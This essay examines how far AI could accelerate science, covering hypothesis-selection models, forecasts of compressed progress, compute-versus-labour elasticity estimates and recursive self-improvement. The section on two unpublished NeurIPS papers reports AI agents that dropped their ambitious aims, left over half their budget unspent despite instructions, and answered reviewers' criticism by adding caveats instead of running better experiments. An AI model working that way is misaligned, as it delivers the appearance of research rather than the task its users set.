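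Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, gets a tighter limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) by modeling a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses is productive, the chance of testing a productive one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If half of all hypotheses are productive, an AI with a *β* of 0.9 finds productive ones only 1.7 times as fast as a researcher with a *β* of 0.1. If one in a hundred is productive, the AI finds them 8.3 times as fast. It can never be more than 9 times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

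Luuk also simulated researchers working through a network of hypotheses in which some findings depend on others. A perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each took 100. So a researcher who chooses well can have a large advantage over others and still progress slowly. Requiring outside authorisation for some steps of a fast, purely digital project reduced the 0.9 chooser's advantage over the 0.1 chooser from 8.6 times to 2.8.

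The ninefold limit depends on how well people choose now, which nobody has measured. Before 2001, physicists' *β* for magnesium diboride was effectively zero, because their rules led them away from it. Even if they had chosen at random, and one compound in 5,000 was worth finding, an AI with a *β* of 0.9 would have been 4,500 times as likely to pick it in any one test. The limit is therefore low only in fields where people already choose fairly well. A *β* of 0.9 may be too high for this example, because an AI trained on the physicists' successes might have learned their rules.

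### A century in a decade

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the benefits AI could bring. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024), a tenfold speed-up.

Amodei's forecast starts only when "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay about the risks of AI, uses the same definition. The lack of tenfold progress so far is therefore not evidence against the forecast.

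Amodei rejects the view that real-world data and social limits would leave a superhuman intelligence with little to add, but he thinks some limits would remain. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra progress that more intelligence brings while other inputs stay the same, and expects them to vary by task and field. He is also very sceptical that science could make 100 years of progress in one year, according to *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader's notes on the essay.

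One of his reasons for optimism, quoted in the same notes, is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, "suggesting skill and not random search". This is only weak evidence that good selection is scarce, because researchers who have made one discovery tend to get more money, staff and equipment for the next. They may also be unusually good at making difficult experiments work.

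He also cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a discovery that people could have made years earlier. Biologists first described its repeated DNA sequences in bacteria in 1987, and 25 years later, in 2012, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that researchers could program the system to cut chosen DNA. But biologists didn't demonstrate that the sequences belong to an immune system until 2007, and they identified the last prerequisite, an essential RNA component, in 2011, only about a year before the 2012 result. Few laboratories worked on the sequences in the 1990s, though, so biologists may have been able to establish these prerequisites sooner.

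*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade. Its model uses an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of US spending on research and development. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour then multiplies research effort by 25 (100^0.7). With the same weight but an elasticity of 0.5, it would multiply effort by only 3.3. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which can't be inferred from labour's share of spending.

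The essay argues that fixed lags of a few years would delay, but not prevent, a century of progress in a decade. That is true if researchers can run many projects at once. Clinical trials and review take about eight years, so AI can't get a given drug to patients ten times faster, but companies could still get ten times as many drugs approved each year if they could run ten times as many trials. It isn't true when each project depends on the last, because the lags add up. A line of research that needs ten successive findings, each from a year-long animal study, takes at least ten years however clever the researchers are.

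Many economists would use an elasticity below 1. They describe research as a chain of tasks limited by its weakest link. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this idea to AI research and distinguishes progress that lets AI do the same tasks with less computing from progress that lets it take over tasks only people could do before.

The difference is large in a simple version with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks at no cost and people do the last tenth as before, output can't rise above ten times its old level. Making the AI cheaper to run doesn't raise that ceiling, but halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises it to 20 times the old level.

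These ceilings assume that staff and money stay where they are. If everyone who used to do the automated tasks moves to the remaining tenth, each of those tasks gets ten times the staff, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. If labour is 70% of research spending and AI did all of it for almost nothing, the same budget would pay for 3.3 times as much of everything else. The 3.3 figure is an upper limit because many research staff work with their hands, and some inputs, such as patients with a rare disease, are hard to buy more of.

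Experiments can also become cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But they expect physical testing to stay expensive unless someone invests heavily in laboratories, so fields where a computer can check the answers would advance much faster than the rest.

### AI research and its own experiments

AI companies could use AI to improve AI, so their own research is an important case for these models. In that research, experimental capacity means computing power, or compute, which researchers use to test new methods by training trial models.

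In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute.

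The companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But leading models also grew, so an experiment of realistic size needed more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate, counting experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. The price of each such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

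The same 27 observations support elasticities of both 2.58 and zero. If *a* is 0.5 and cognitive work increases a hundredfold, research output rises about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and doesn't rise at all with an elasticity of zero.

The right estimate depends largely on how well small experiments predict results in large models. This is the same question of predictive validity that arises with experiments on mice. If a trial at a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand useful trials with the compute that one full-sized trial would need.

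The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. A later estimate is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio they assumed. A constant error in the ratio would not affect their estimates, but they could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the years.

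In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call those estimates inconclusive. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same ability from less compute. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 15% more research effort eventually brings 15% more efficiency. One extra point would then lead to another if it made AI research at least 15% more productive.

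Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The observed gain is therefore about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a more than ninefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation uses rough estimates throughout, and the threshold would change if progress no longer kept pace with research inputs. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

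Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In a study that the research organisation METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

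### An experiment with two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can do the part of research that has no fixed score to improve. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the AI agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work.

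The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after testing them on small data sets they had picked by hand or invented. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

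A lack of resources doesn't explain the failure. Both agents finished with hours left and over half of their $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems identified many of the faults that the researchers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running a better experiment.

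The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The test also covered only two papers. A repeat of one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably isn't specific to one system. But companies have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers.

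Other evidence suggests that AI systems' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions that people and Claude made during AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic sells Claude, and choosing the next step in someone else's project is easier than running a project for six days. Both results could be right, because an agent that makes good individual decisions can still fail to notice that the whole project isn't making progress.

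### Whether AI will choose better questions

AI may also change which questions scientists ask. Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41 million research papers and found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, according to Asimov Press. But papers that use AI collectively cover a range of topics about 5% narrower, probably because AI is most useful where data are already plentiful, which draws researchers towards established problems.

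A 5% difference is small, and a narrower range of topics isn't always worse in a young field. Much of the AI in those papers was also specialised machine learning that needed a large data set, whereas today's language models can work from a few articles. The finding is better evidence about how scientists have used AI than about what it could do if somebody asked it for neglected questions. But the same incentives will apply to new tools, because researchers who need papers quickly will use AI where it produces them quickly.

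Alvin Djajadikerta, in the Asimov Press essay, calls the danger "hypernormal science", in which scientists get better at predicting within their existing theories but worse at asking new kinds of question. One of his examples is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century. Farr found that people on low ground were more likely to die, and took this as evidence that bad air collected there. In fact, low-lying districts were closer to the polluted Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but would not have discovered a microbe in the water, because the records contained nothing about microbes.

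The essay also describes a model that researchers trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' orbits accurately, but the researchers found no sign that it had learned a law of gravity. Systems meant to carry out whole research projects have a related problem. They have to judge their own ideas, usually by checking whether an idea fits established results or would pass peer review, and a really new idea might do badly on both counts.

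These examples are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a new theory, but weaker evidence that AI can't find one. Other programs search directly for simple equations. One, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 test equations taken from a set of physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. But people already knew those equations and had chosen the variables, and choosing the variables was the step Farr got wrong.

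Many late discoveries needed no new theory. Finding superconductivity in magnesium diboride took a standard test on a low-ranked compound, and most neglected genes can be studied with the same kinds of experiments as famous ones. An AI could help in such cases if its users told it to include options that the usual rules exclude. This is the easier kind of question selection, which is choosing well from an existing list.

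Companies can train a model to write proofs and computer programs by rewarding answers that pass a quick check. Choosing between whole theories is harder to teach because it can take decades to learn whether a line of research turned out well.

In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers kept looking for Vulcan for decades, as anyone trained on the success with Neptune would have, but it doesn't exist. Albert Einstein explained the irregularity in 1915 with his general theory of relativity.

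Scientists are sometimes right to persist with an idea that the evidence seems to contradict. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception, and better measurements did not remove it. About a century later, chemists learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout had been largely right, but nobody in 1850 could have known whether his supporters' persistence was good judgment or stubbornness.

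One solution is to keep several competing lines of research going, which AI could make easier wherever the work needs only thought. DeBardeleben suggests giving the same problem to several models that start from different assumptions, but warns that they may still share mistakes if they learned from the same data. Researchers who need experiments to test the competing ideas also have to compete for the same laboratories.

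AI can still get better at the many choices that have quick feedback. But like people, it will probably improve first in fields with cheap, fast tests, where a bad choice matters least.

### What to ask about a field

Forecasters can start with a test that DeBardeleben proposes for organisations, which is to find the step that already produces work faster than the next step can absorb it. If 68,000 likely superconductors are waiting to be made, more candidates will help very little. But finding a queue doesn't explain why it exists. Many genes also remain neglected, for reasons that have as much to do with careers and reagents as with a shortage of experiments.

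To help separate the causes, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Other fields could replace compute with their own scarce equipment. The answers also give a rough idea of the elasticity. Suppose a manager expects 33% more progress from doubling either input alone, and 100% more from doubling both. Multiplying the separate gains gives 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.8. Because this is less than 2, the elasticity is below 1, and in this example it is 0.5. If the product were more than 2, the elasticity would be above 1.

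To cover question selection, the survey also needs an estimate of how much progress the field would make with the same staff and equipment if it replaced the least promising half of its projects. Managers may estimate this badly because they chose the projects. The field's current success rate is a useful check. If half of all tests already succeed, the field has little to gain from choosing better, unless the successes are trivial.

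How much AI helps a field also depends on how long each experiment takes and whether the next has to wait for it. Two fields can each run 1,000 experiments a year and benefit by very different amounts. If one starts all 1,000 in January, its researchers may learn from the results only once a year. If the other runs them one at a time and each takes an hour, an AI that is better at choosing experiments can use each result to pick the next one.

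The forecaster should then ask whether experimental capacity is likely to grow. Robots can mix chemicals all night, so money can fund more experiments of that kind. It can't provide many more patients with a rare disease, or more hours of darkness for an existing telescope. Where permits or committees cause the delay, growth depends on whether anyone is willing to change the rules.

Finally, a forecast needs a countable outcome. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. That figure measures how much cognitive work the company uses, which he notes does not necessarily turn into scientific progress. For medicine, a better measure would be the number of useful new drugs approved each year. If a much better AI began designing drugs in 2027 and the first of those drugs entered trials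 that year, they would reach most patients around 2035 at the usual pace.
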